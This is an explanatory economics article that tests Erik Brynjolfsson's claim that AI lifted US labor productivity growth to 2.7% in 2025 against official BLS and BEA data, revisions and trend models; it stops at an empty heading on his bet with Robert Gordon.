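# Brynjolfsson's claim that AI is raising US productivity growth

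## What did Brynjolfsson claim, and what do the terms mean?

In mid-February 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson published an article in the *Financial Times*, "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible". He estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% annual average he gave for the past decade, and argued that artificial intelligence was part of the reason. Productivity here means labor productivity, which is real output (goods and services, adjusted for price changes) per hour worked. Its growth limits how fast incomes can grow over the long run. If the 2.7% rate lasted, output per hour would double in about 26 years, compared with about 50 years at 1.4%.

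Brynjolfsson claimed that US productivity growth rose and that AI helped to raise it. Official statistics can confirm or refute the first claim. National totals alone can't establish the second, because output per hour can rise for many reasons, including better machines, better-trained staff, or a boom that keeps workers busy.

### The argument of the article

Brynjolfsson's argument started from a revision to US jobs data. On 11 February the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that measures employment and productivity, cut its count of the jobs that US employers added in 2025. The count fell from the 584,000 first reported to 181,000, far below the 1.46 million added in 2024, according to Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. Brynjolfsson used the difference, about 403,000 jobs. Carrigan (2026), in *The AI-productivity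 pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying*, quotes the opening of Brynjolfsson's article, where he called the new data a "striking corrective" to the belief that AI had yet to affect the economy as a whole.

Output, meanwhile, had held up. Brynjolfsson cited real GDP growth of 3.7% for the fourth quarter of 2025. This is an annualized rate, meaning how much GDP would grow over a full year at that quarter's pace. It was a running estimate, since the government had not yet published its own figure. He described the combination of high output and "significantly lower labour input" as a decoupling, and as the "hallmark of productivity growth". The phrase about labor is imprecise, because US payrolls still grew in 2025, though by much less than the first reports had suggested.

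Brynjolfsson derived the 2.7% from these two movements and what he called his own updated analysis. He also proposed a reason for the gain to appear three years after the release of ChatGPT. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology (one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity did) first spend heavily on equipment, training and reorganization. This spending adds little to measured output for a while, and the returns come later. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, and Brynjolfsson thought the 2025 data marked the shift from an "investment phase" to a "harvest phase".

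He also cited some evidence from inside firms. He and his co-authors Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen had found that junior recruitment fell by roughly 16% in occupations exposed to AI, which he took as a sign that companies were giving some entry-level tasks to AI. He had also found some businesses, "a small cohort of power users" as Ma quotes him, that used AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) to run whole streams of work from start to finish, completing in hours what used to take weeks. He acknowledged that many businesses still used AI in minimal ways.

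That last admission is hard to reconcile with a national take-off. Suppose the power users account for 5% of US output. To produce all of the extra 1.3 percentage points (2.7 minus 1.4), they would have had to raise their productivity by about 26% in a single year, with everyone else carrying on as before. A firm that really does compress weeks of work into hours could manage that, but an average gain that large across one-twentieth of the economy is harder to believe. However, Brynjolfsson did not need AI to explain the whole gap, and the 2.7% is growth from all causes, not an estimate of AI's contribution.

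The article's text was more cautious than its headline. He called productivity figures "famously volatile" and said that confirming a new long-term trend would take "several more periods of sustained growth", in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?* Ma reports a further caveat, that geopolitical or monetary trouble could cancel the gains.

### Output, hours and what lies behind them

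A bakery is enough to show how a revision to job counts can change productivity. Suppose that in one year its staff bake 1,000 loaves in 100 hours, or 10 loaves an hour. The next year they bake 1,030 loaves in 101 hours, or about 10.2 an hour. Output has grown by 3%, hours by 1%, and output per hour by 1.98%, which is very nearly 3 minus 1. The exact relation, with *g* for growth, is

productivity growth = (*g* of output − *g* of hours) ÷ (1 + *g* of hours),

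and because hours seldom grow by more than a few percent in a year, the divisor is close to 1 and simple subtraction does almost as well.

If the owner then checks the time sheets and finds that the staff worked only 100 hours in the second year, not 101, measured productivity growth rises from about 2% to 3%. The correction doesn't change the number of loaves or ovens. Brynjolfsson reasons the same way about the 2025 job figures, in which the same output came from fewer workers than the statisticians had thought.

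The United States has a little under 160 million payroll jobs, so the revision of 403,000 jobs was about a quarter of 1% of the total. If hours moved in step with jobs, the revision added about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth over the year, which is too little to raise it from 1.4% to 2.7%. Most of the growth that Brynjolfsson described came from an economy that was already expanding much faster than its workforce before the revision.

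Jobs are also only a stand-in for hours, as GDP is for the relevant output. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook, the official measure of hours includes those of the self-employed and of unpaid workers in family businesses, and leaves out paid vacations. The headline figure covers the nonfarm business sector, which makes up about 76% of GDP and excludes farms, general government, households and the nonprofits that serve them. It leaves out government and nonprofits because their output is estimated mainly from staff pay, so measured output moves with measured input and measured productivity hardly grows, whatever the real change. Subtracting job growth from GDP growth therefore gives a rough estimate, which can miss the official figure by several tenths of a percentage point.

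Total factor productivity (TFP), unlike labor productivity, measures output per unit of labor and capital combined. TFP growth is the part of output growth that remains after statisticians account for increases in hours worked, workers' skills and equipment.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* explains the difference with an example about digging trenches. Alice employs ten people who dig a mile of trench a day by hand. Bob digs the same mile with two people and an excavator that costs as much as eight more workers. His labor productivity is five times Alice's, but his total factor productivity (TFP) is the same because his combined inputs cost the same. Carlos also has two workers and an excavator but digs a mile and a half, so his TFP is higher than Alice's and Bob's. The 2.7% in Brynjolfsson's article refers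 to labor productivity, or output per hour, so an economy of businesses like Bob's could produce that figure as easily as an economy of businesses like Carlos's.

### How fast is 2.7%?

Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist who developed the J-curve theory with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, compares US productivity growth across periods in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Economic Innovation Group, August 2026). Productivity grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, as businesses adopted the internet and cheap computing, and by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s. From mid-2022, after the distortions of the pandemic had passed, it grew by about 2.2% a year. At the end of 2024, the BLS calculated the average since 1947 as 2.1%.

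Productivity growth of 2.7% is fast compared with the 2010s but unremarkable compared with the late 1990s. Syverson notes that earlier general-purpose technologies brought growth above 2.5% for a decade or longer, and people became richer because the growth lasted. One year of growth at 2.7% instead of 1.4% leaves output per hour 1.3% higher, while ten years would leave it about 14% higher.

Brynjolfsson's "near doubling" also depends on his baseline. He compared 2025 with the average of a slow decade, not with 2024. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) had reported eleven months before his article that the Labor Department's figure for 2024 was already 2.7%, so if a take-off occurred, it began before 2025.

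### Who is making the claim

Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, has studied computers and productivity for most of his career. He was among the first researchers to measure what information technology contributes to productivity and how much of that contribution depends on how firms reorganize around it, according to the lab's *Erik Brynjolfsson* page. When he described a harvest in the *Financial Times*, he was applying that earlier work to AI.

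Brynjolfsson had predicted this in an interview with Fortune (2023), where he said he expected AI to roughly double productivity growth in the coming decade. He also has a bet with Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University known for doubting that recent inventions can match those of the past. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in the private nonfarm business sector grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. McAfee (2026), in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, recounts the terms and Gordon's objection that growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s, so it would have to be more than 60% faster for Brynjolfsson to win. (Gordon's 1.1% is well below Syverson's 1.5% for the same decade, probably in part because the data were later revised and otherwise because they chose different start and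 end dates.) The bet counts productivity growth from any source, so Brynjolfsson could win even if AI contributed very little.

Brynjolfsson has a financial interest in AI. He co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps large organizations assess and measure the value of generative AI, as the World Economic Forum's *Erik Brynjolfsson* profile states. Rock and McAfee, two of the most sympathetic commentators on the article, are also co-founders. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* mentions the connection in its headline. Anyone can check the growth rate he claims against government data that Workhelix plays no part in producing, but attributing the growth to AI depends much more on judgment, so readers have more reason to want the opinion of people without a financial stake.

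### First reactions

Economists who commented in February 2026 disagreed less about the growth rate than about whether AI had anything to do with it. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, published a note titled *Waiting for the AI J-Curve* on the same weekend as the coverage of Brynjolfsson's article. He adapted the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, writing that AI was everywhere "except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Slok saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins and expected earnings of the S&P 493, which is the S&P 500 without the seven biggest technology firms. He wrote that there might or might not be a J-curve for AI.

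Slok argued that competition among the companies that build language models is pushing the price of using them toward zero, so the value will come from the industries that use them and will depend on how well they do so. He concluded that AI would probably enhance labor in some sectors without replacing it in all of them. But workers whose labor AI enhances produce more per hour, which is productivity growth. Slok and Brynjolfsson could therefore agree about where AI's gains will come from and differ only over whether those gains had arrived by the end of 2025. Slok's flat statement that AI was absent from the productivity data is hard to assess, because the data showed healthy growth but do not record its cause.

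Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, gave Brynjolfsson qualified support. In Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics*, he quoted the key passage and acknowledged that caution was reasonable, but added that the figures "hardly push the other way". This is a fair assessment, because strong productivity growth in 2025 is at least consistent with Brynjolfsson's explanation, whereas weak growth would have counted against it.

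Stephen Brown of the forecasting firm Capital Economics had gone further earlier in the month, before the job revision. In information and communication technology, output rose again in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell again. In *AI already making a big contribution to productivity growth*, Capital Economics called this a clear sign that AI was having an effect. Brown thought excessive hiring during the pandemic explained technology companies' earlier job cuts, but not why the cuts continued through a boom. He granted that other factors had helped elsewhere in the economy, though the gains were concentrated in the service industries that were adopting AI fastest.

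This kind of evidence bears more directly on cause than any national total can. But it is weaker for the industry Brown led with, information and communication, because companies there build and sell AI as well as use it. Their output would rise during a rush to buy AI services even if the services did nothing for the buyers. The Decoder made a related objection to Brynjolfsson's argument, that spending on AI data centers might account for much of the GDP growth he cited, and considered this his most obvious oversight.

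Even the article's supporters did not all mean the same thing by "AI". Rock told McAfee that the AI now showing up in the productivity statistics was probably the machine learning of the 2010s, the kind that ranks search results and forecasts demand, and that generative AI was still too new to show up. If Rock is right, Brynjolfsson could be correct that AI is raising productivity growth even though the agents and power users in his article had almost no part in it.

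Opinion moved a little in Brynjolfsson's direction over the following weeks. Alex Imas, an economist who keeps a running survey of the research, had written that the gains found in studies of individual workplaces were not yet showing up in national figures. In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he wrote that the newest data did show signs of them, and that Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, now agreed with Brynjolfsson. Imas added that this was not the final word. He also left his older summary, that AI's effect has yet to appear clearly in the aggregate data, further down the same page.

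## Was US productivity growth really 2.7% in 2025?

Growth was probably lower than 2.7%, though Brynjolfsson's estimate was fairly close. Productivity in the nonfarm business sector was 2.3% higher in 2025 than in 2024, according to the November edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, it grew by 2.4%. Both figures may change again, but as they stand, Brynjolfsson overstated the year's growth by 0.3 or 0.4 of a percentage point. He wrote before the government had published any estimate of fourth-quarter GDP, and the number he used instead turned out to be far too high.

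### The job count

BLS estimates payroll jobs each month from a survey of employers. New businesses take time to enter the survey, so BLS adds a model-based estimate of the jobs that opening and closing firms create and destroy. Once a year, in the benchmark revision, it corrects the results against nearly complete job counts from unemployment insurance tax records. The revision that BLS published on 11 February in *The Employment Situation* (2026) was unusually large and lowered the count for March 2025 by 898,000 jobs. Before seasonal adjustment, the cut was 0.5% of all payroll jobs, compared with an average revision of 0.2%, up or down, over the previous ten years.

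Brynjolfsson's 403,000 is only part of this correction. The old count was about 626,000 jobs too high in December 2024 and 1,029,000 too high in December 2025. The difference, 403,000, is how much the correction lowered job growth during 2025. More of the overcount built up before 2025 than during it, and when BLS put the new job data into its productivity figures, it raised productivity growth for 2024 as well, by 0.2 percentage points.

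Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Increases More than Expected in Q4* (2026) shows that the revision raised growth over the four quarters ending in the third quarter of 2025 from 1.9% to 2.4%. That half-point increase is about twice what the revision adds to calendar year 2025, probably because the four quarters include part of the second half of 2024.

### The estimate of fourth-quarter GDP

Brynjolfsson's other input, fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7%, matches the 10 February estimate from GDPNow, a model run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. GDPNow estimates a quarter's growth from the monthly data available so far, and the estimate changes as new data arrive. The Atlanta Fed (2026) describes it as "a running estimate" and warns that it is not an official forecast. The bank's staff do not adjust the result using their own judgment. Eight days earlier, the estimate was 4.2%, according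 to the Atlanta Fed text reproduced in climateerinvest's *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Estimate For Q4 GDP Growth Now Down To 3.7%* (2026).

Other running estimates were lower. The Capital Spectator's *US Growth Expected To Moderate In Next Week's Q4 GDP Report* collected several of them, found a median of 2.7%, and described GDPNow as the high outlier. investingLive's *Atlanta Fed GDP now growth estimate for the 1st quarter 3.1%* (2026) reports that GDPNow had fallen to 3.0% by the time the official number appeared. Economists in a Reuters survey also expected 3.0% on average.

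The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that compiles GDP, first estimated fourth-quarter GDP growth at 1.4%. It published that figure in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) on 20 February, within days of Brynjolfsson's article. *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) lowered the figure to 0.7% on 13 March, after new data showed weaker exports, health care spending and software investment than BEA had assumed. BEA lowered it again on 9 April, to 0.5%, mainly because wholesalers had added less to their inventories.

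Brynjolfsson could not have known any of this in mid-February, and the economists Reuters surveyed were badly wrong too. But he described 3.7% as the fourth quarter's growth rate, although it was one model's provisional estimate and higher than most others available at the time.

### Reconstructing the 2.7%

Brynjolfsson attributed the 2.7% to "my own updated analysis", and the passage of his article that Marginal Revolution reprints contains no working. The calculation below is therefore a reconstruction, and he may have reached the figure by another route. It uses his own two inputs and the GDP growth of the three earlier quarters, which Fox Business' *US economy grew at 0.5% in fourth quarter* lists as −0.6%, 3.8% and 4.4% at annualized rates. The average of four annualized rates is very nearly the growth from the end of one year to the end of the next:

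(−0.6 + 3.8 + 4.4 + 3.7) ÷ 4 = 2.8%.

Payrolls grew by 181,000 from a base of 158.3 million, or about 0.1%. Subtracting that from 2.8% leaves 2.7%, which is Brynjolfsson's figure.

The same calculation can be run with other values for either input, to find out how much each one mattered.

| Fourth-quarter GDP growth | Result with 181,000 new jobs (revised) | Result with 584,000 new jobs (old count) |
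|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (GDPNow, 10 February) | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 2.7% (median running estimate) | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 1.4% (BEA, 20 February) | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.7% (BEA, 13 March) | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.5% (BEA, 9 April) | 1.9% | 1.7% |

Brynjolfsson built his article around the new job data, but his 2.7% result depended far more on a running estimate of GDP that was superseded after ten days. Going back to the old job count lowers the result by about a quarter of a percentage point, while replacing the running estimate with the GDP figure from April lowers it by 0.8 points. Using the median of the running estimates would have given 2.5%, a change about as large as the one from the job revision.

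Counting jobs instead of hours caused a much smaller error. BLS later found that hours worked in the nonfarm business sector grew by 0.2% over the same four quarters, 0.1 percentage points more than payrolls.

### The official figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first productivity figures for the whole of 2025 on 5 March, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has revised them several times since, as better data on output arrived.

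| Release date | Annual average growth, 2024 to 2025 | Fourth-quarter growth, Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | Q4 2025 alone, annualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2026 | 2.2% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 24 March 2026 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 5 November 2026 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

For almost three weeks in March, one official measure was slightly above Brynjolfsson's estimate. That ended when the second GDP estimate cut fourth-quarter growth in nonfarm business output from 2.6% to 1.5%. Reuters reported that economists had expected a smaller cut to productivity growth than the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) announced. After the third GDP estimate, fourth-quarter productivity growth fell further, to 1.6%, the figure in the June edition of the BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

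The November increase in the annual average had a different cause. On 30 September, BEA published its yearly revision of the national accounts, which changed output figures back to 2021. The revision raised estimated growth in nonfarm business output for 2025 from 2.5% to 2.7%, while growth in hours stayed at 0.4%.

Annual average growth compares average productivity across 2025 with the average across 2024, while fourth-quarter growth compares the fourth quarter of 2025 with the fourth quarter of 2024. For example, a bakery might bake 100 loaves per shift throughout its first year, then 101, 102, 103 and 104 in the four quarters of its second. Its annual average growth in the second year is 2.5%, because the average rises from 100 to 102.5, but its fourth-quarter growth is 4%. If it stays at 104 throughout the third year, fourth-quarter growth is zero, but annual average growth is still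 about 1.5%, because the second year's improvements are in place for the whole of the third.

Fourth-quarter growth better matches a claim about what happened during 2025. It is also more sensitive to revisions than the annual average, because it depends on only two quarters and a revision to either one changes it by nearly the same amount. Between March and November, downward revisions to the fourth quarter of 2025 lowered this measure by 0.4 percentage points, while the annual average ended slightly higher than it began. Brynjolfsson did not specify which measure he meant. If the reconstruction is right, he was estimating fourth-quarter growth, and readers who compared his 2.7% with the annual average of 2.2% were comparing two different measures.

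### Why GDP was weaker than business output

The reconstruction gives 1.9% with the final GDP estimate, below the official 2.4%. Part of the gap comes from the federal government shutdown of 1 October to 12 November 2025.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) counts federal employees' work in GDP, so real GDP fell when agencies sent them home. The employees later received back pay, so the government's wage bill in dollars did not change, and BEA recorded a smaller quantity of services at a temporarily higher price. It estimates that the lost work took about 1.0 percentage point off annualized growth in the fourth quarter, or about a quarter of a point off growth over the year. Government value added fell at an annualized rate of 7.8% that quarter, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

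The nonfarm business sector excludes general government, so this lost work does not directly reduce the sector's output. Some businesses suffered indirectly, for example when federal employees with delayed paychecks spent less, but BEA cannot separate those effects from everything else that happened in the quarter.

The shutdown is only part of the explanation, because government hardly grew over the year as a whole. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Charting the Economy* (2026) reports that government value added rose by less than 0.1% in 2025, compared with 2.7% for private service industries and 1.2% for private goods producers. Using GDP as a stand-in for business output in such a year underestimates productivity growth.

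The reconstructed calculation contains two large errors that nearly cancel. Real GDP grew by 2.2% between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, based on the dollar levels in the Joint Economic Committee's *Q4 2025 GDP Update* (2026), which uses BEA's advance estimate. Brynjolfsson's inputs imply 2.8%, 0.6 percentage points too high. But nonfarm business output grew by 3.0%, according to the data available in early March, so using GDP in its place made the result 0.8 points too low. His 2.7% was therefore close to the first official figure of 2.8% largely by luck.

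### Was growth stronger than the output data suggest?

One could reasonably argue in the spring of 2026 that GDP understated the economy's growth. BEA also calculates gross domestic income (GDI), the total income that people and companies earn from production. In principle GDI equals GDP, since every dollar spent on output becomes somebody's income, but BEA uses different data for each and the two rarely match. In the fourth quarter real GDI grew at an annualized rate of 2.6%, while real GDP grew at 0.5%. For 2025 as a whole the gap was smaller, with GDI growing 2.4% and GDP 2.1%. Michael Pearce of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics told Fox Business that GDI was the better gauge and that the core of the economy was still growing at a healthy pace.

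If Pearce was right, productivity growth in 2025 could have been a few tenths of a percentage point higher than BLS reported, and close to Brynjolfsson's 2.7%. The September overhaul weakened this argument. BLS publishes a separate productivity figure for nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP, and it calculates their output from costs and incomes. The overhaul lowered that figure for 2025 from 2.9% growth to 2.1%, below the figure for the nonfarm business sector.

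The fourth-quarter data also have gaps that revisions cannot completely fill. BLS could not collect October consumer prices during the shutdown, so BEA estimated them from September and November prices. BLS also has no October results from its household survey, which it uses to count the hours of the self-employed. Neither gap is likely to change full-year growth much, but both are reasons to be cautious about a single quarter's figure.

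### 2024 was faster

The official figures are stronger evidence against a take-off in 2025 than against the 2.7% figure. Annual average productivity growth was 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, so growth slowed in the year of the supposed take-off. Fourth-quarter growth also slowed, but by less, from 2.6% in 2024 to 2.4% in 2025.

Growth was also very uneven within 2025, with nearly all of the year's gain coming in the second and third quarters. At annualized rates, productivity fell 0.1% in the first quarter, rose 4.2% in the second and 4.5% in the third, and rose 1.2% in the fourth. When the first figures came out in March, Capital Economics' *US Productivity (Q4 2025)* called the annual average "hardly spectacular" but said the stronger second half pointed to faster growth in 2026. Revisions have since reduced average growth in the second half from 4.0% to just under 3%.

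The estimate for 2024 shows how much these figures can be revised. In March 2025 the Labor Department put productivity growth for 2024 at 2.7%. By early 2026 the figure was 2.8%, the new job data raised it to 3.0% in March, and the overhaul of the national accounts raised it to 3.2%. That half-point revision, over about twenty months, is larger than the gap between Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025 and the current official one. His 2.7% could still turn out to be right, but a downward revision of the same size would put 2025 at 1.8%.

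### Nearly double what?

If the "past decade" behind Brynjolfsson's 1.4% baseline means the ten years to 2024, the official series does not support that average. The BLS productivity index rose from 100 in 2017 to 115.8 in 2024, or about 2.1% a year. Even if productivity had not grown at all in the three years before 2017, the ten-year average would be about 1.5%.

Productivity did grow in those years. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, CSIS economist Philip Luck puts growth at about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019. If productivity also grew at that rate in the three missing years, growth averaged about 1.9% a year over the ten years to 2024. Brynjolfsson's older data would have given almost the same average, because adding 0.4 of a percentage point to one year's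 growth changes a ten-year average by only a few hundredths of a point.

The 1.4% fits the years before the pandemic much better. It falls between Luck's 1.3% and the 1.5% that BLS calculates for the last full business cycle, from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019. Those years are a reasonable benchmark for judging whether the 2020s differ from the 2010s, but they are not "the past decade" in an article about 2025.

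The size of the acceleration depends heavily on the baseline. The official 2.3% growth rate for 2025 is about two-thirds higher than 1.4%, which is a large increase but well short of double. It is about a fifth higher than 1.9%, and close to the 2.2% that BLS gives as the average since 1947.

Luck also finds that growth has nearly doubled, but he compares average growth since 2022, which is 2.4% a year, with growth from 2013 to 2019. His comparison doesn't rely on one volatile year, but it starts from a low point, because productivity fell by 1.5% in 2022, according to the figures BLS published in March. Measured from 2021, growth through 2025 averages only about 1.5% a year, no better than before the pandemic. Neither starting point is ideal, because the pandemic was distorting output and hours in both years.

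Measuring from the end of 2019, before those distortions began, avoids the problem. From then to the end of 2025, productivity grew by 2.2% a year on the March figures, compared with 1.5% in the previous cycle. That improvement of 0.7 of a point, averaged over six years, is about half the 1.3 points that Brynjolfsson described. The 2.2% rate also puts him ahead in his bet with Robert Gordon that growth in the 2020s will average more than 1.8% a year. To win, he needs growth of only about 1.2% a year from 2026 to 2029.

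## Did the faster growth continue in 2026?

Productivity grew in 2026 at about the same pace as in 2025. In the third quarter it was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026), which covers the BLS release of 8 December. That matches the growth between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025. Quarterly growth rates were much more erratic, and BLS revised all three upward late in the year. The quarterly rates in the table are annualized.

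| Quarter of 2026 | First estimate | Interim estimates | Latest estimate | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8% (May) | 0.3% (June), 0.8% (August) | 1.4% (November) | 2.8% |
| Second | 1.4% (August) | 1.4% (September) | 2.1% (November) | 2.3% |
| Third | 3.6% (November) | none | 4.9% (December) | 2.4% |

Nearly all of these revisions came from changes to the output estimates. In June the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of first-quarter output growth from 1.5% to 1.0% without revising hours, and in August it reversed the cut. The annual revision of the national accounts then raised the figures for the first two quarters. The third-quarter figure rose in December because BEA had raised its estimate of GDP growth for that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%.

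Revisions have considerably changed the estimates of productivity growth in 2026. Data available in September showed an annualized rate of only 1.1% in the first half of the year, closer to the pace of the 2010s than to the faster growth Brynjolfsson described. In August, Haver Analytics' *Productivity* (2026) said the gains had "lost a bit of vigor" and attributed this to slow growth in output. The latest estimates for the first half average about 1.75%, and including the third quarter raises the average to 2.8%. That is slightly above Brynjolfsson's 2.7% for 2025, but the average was 2.4% until the December release.

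### Why single quarters swing so much

Annualizing magnifies small changes. An annualized rate of 4.9% means output per hour rose by about 1.2% within the quarter, while 3.6% means it rose by about 0.9%. The December revision therefore changed the estimated level of output per hour by only about 0.3%, but the headline rate by 1.3 percentage points. It changed growth from a year earlier by 0.3 points, from 2.1% to 2.4%.

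Output growth also varies much more from quarter to quarter than growth in hours. From the start of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, nonfarm business output grew at an annualized rate of between about zero and about 5%, while growth in hours stayed between −0.2% and 0.9%. Employers seldom hire or dismiss people in response to one quarter's sales, so when sales are weak, productivity growth is usually weak too.

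There may also be a seasonal pattern. The first quarter was the weakest of the year in 2024 and 2025, and is the weakest so far in 2026. BLS adjusts its data for the time of year, but the adjustment might be incomplete, though three years in a row could also be chance. Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes most of any such pattern and spreads the effect of one unusual quarter over four. Since the start of 2025, growth measured this way has stayed between 2.3% and 2.8%, while the annualized quarterly rate has ranged from −0.1% to 4.9%.

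Growth from a year earlier is steadier than quarterly growth, but BLS can still revise it heavily. Batten reported in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* that BLS first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.9% for the quarter and 1.9% from a year earlier. BLS now puts those figures at 4.5% and 2.7%. The year-over-year figure changed more because the corrections to jobs and output also altered the preceding quarters.

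### A return to the long-run average

The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates that productivity grew by 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, as output grew by 2.7% a year and hours by 0.4%. Productivity growth was slower in the previous business cycle (2007 to 2019), at 1.5% a year, but has also averaged 2.2% since 1947. The 2.2% figure for the current cycle dates from November, and the December revision raises it by only about 0.05 of a percentage point.

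By this measure, US productivity growth has returned to its normal rate after an unusually slow period. This is an improvement, but a smaller one than a "take-off" would be.

However, productivity has rarely grown at its average rate for long. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, puts growth at 2.7% a year in the quarter century after the Second World War and about 1.5% in the two decades to 1994. Growth then rose during the internet boom and slowed in the 2010s. A rate of 2.2% lies between the fast and slow periods, so it could be the start of another fast period or a few good years in a slow one.

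The size of the improvement also depends on which slow period is used for comparison, and using the 2010s alone exaggerates it. Gordon and Sayed (2024) found that productivity in the private business sector grew by 1.1% a year from 2010 to 2019, but would have grown by 1.9% without the effects of layoffs in the preceding recession and the rehiring that followed. Employers had cut staff so deeply that output per hour jumped, and rehiring then held growth down for years. The BLS average of 1.5% is less affected because its cycle includes both the jump and the later drag, so the gain of 0.7 points over that cycle is the fairer comparison.

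### How economists test for a lasting change

In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (May 2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster used a regime-switching model to try to distinguish a new era of high productivity growth from a temporary run of strong growth. A regime is a long period in which productivity growth fluctuates around a fairly stable average, such as the high average of the late 1990s or the low one of the 2010s. Regimes can't be observed directly, so the model uses the history of growth rates to calculate the probability that each quarter belonged to a high-growth regime.

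The core of the reasoning is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

new odds of a high regime = old odds × (chance of this quarter's growth in a high regime ÷ chance of it in a low regime).

A model of this kind also allows for a small chance, each quarter, that the economy has switched from one regime to the other.

It takes years of data to be confident about whether the economy is in a high-growth or low-growth regime, because the gap between the two is small compared with the quarterly noise. Suppose, for illustration, that growth averages 3% in the high regime and 1.5% in the low one, and that quarterly rates are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Growth of 4.9% in a quarter is then about 1.9 times as likely in the high regime as in the low one, so it would raise the probability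 of the high regime from 50% to about 65%. Growth of 1.4% would lower it from 50% to 45%, and growth of 2.1% would hardly change it. Together, the three quarters of 2026 would raise it from 50% to only about 60%, assuming the economy didn't switch regimes.

Using data to the end of 2025, Abdelrahman and Foerster put the probability of a high-growth regime at about 57% based on labor productivity and 21% based on total factor productivity (TFP). Their TFP series is utilization-adjusted, meaning it removes the estimated effect of how hard firms are working their existing staff and machines. TFP gives the weaker signal because it does not count gains from giving workers more equipment and software. Neither result is strong evidence of a high-growth regime, since even the higher probability is close to 50%.

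A rerun today might give a somewhat higher figure for labor productivity, since BLS has revised growth in 2024 and 2025 upward and the third quarter of 2026 was strong. There is less reason to expect a higher figure for TFP, because Luck's article for CSIS reports that utilization-adjusted TFP grew by 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026.

### The comparison with the 1990s

Abdelrahman and Foerster were nonetheless cautiously optimistic, because the early stages of the 1990s boom had looked similar. From about the middle of 1996, labor productivity began to grow faster than TFP, as it has in the past few years. In their model, with all the data to 2025, both measures point clearly to a high-growth regime in the late 1990s. But that result benefits from hindsight, since the model uses data from the strong years that followed to classify the earlier ones.

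Abdelrahman and Foerster therefore ran the model again with data ending in 1997. The probabilities were rising in 1996 and 1997, and labor productivity gave the more optimistic signal, but neither measure established that a boom had begun. Economists at the time knew even less, because they had only preliminary data, while the model used the revised series.

The comparison with the 1990s is a good reason not to dismiss a boom just because the probabilities are unimpressive, but it is weaker evidence that a boom is under way. The 1990s are a single case, and people choose them for comparison because a boom followed. Interpreting a reading of 57% would also require knowing how often the model produced similar readings before growth faded.

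Strong productivity growth has faded before. In 2021, after BLS reported annualized growth of 5.4% for the first quarter, Brynjolfsson and a co-author predicted a surge that would match or surpass that of the 1990s. Productivity fell in 2022.

Another method is to estimate the trend directly. Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, used a Hodrick–Prescott filter, which fits a line to a jagged series by balancing closeness to the data against smoothness. He put trend growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 2.5% a year, the strongest since the revival of 1997 to 2005, compared with less than 2% between 2009 and 2019. This method is least reliable at the end of the series, which is the part that matters here. With no later data to steady it, the line bends toward the most recent figures, so a temporary run of good years looks much like a lasting change. The filter doesn't estimate how likely each is.

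Fleming also raises a possible problem with the hours data that would affect both the trend and the regime probabilities. Many businesses include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they report to the BLS survey. BLS corrects the survey with unemployment insurance records, which can miss these workers because they require names and Social Security numbers. If the number missing grew over 2024 and 2025, BLS has undercounted hours and overstated productivity growth. Fleming does not estimate the size of this effect. If BLS was missing an additional 0.5% of all hours by the end of 2025, measured productivity growth would be about a quarter of a percentage point too high in each of the two years.

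### How the bet with Gordon stands

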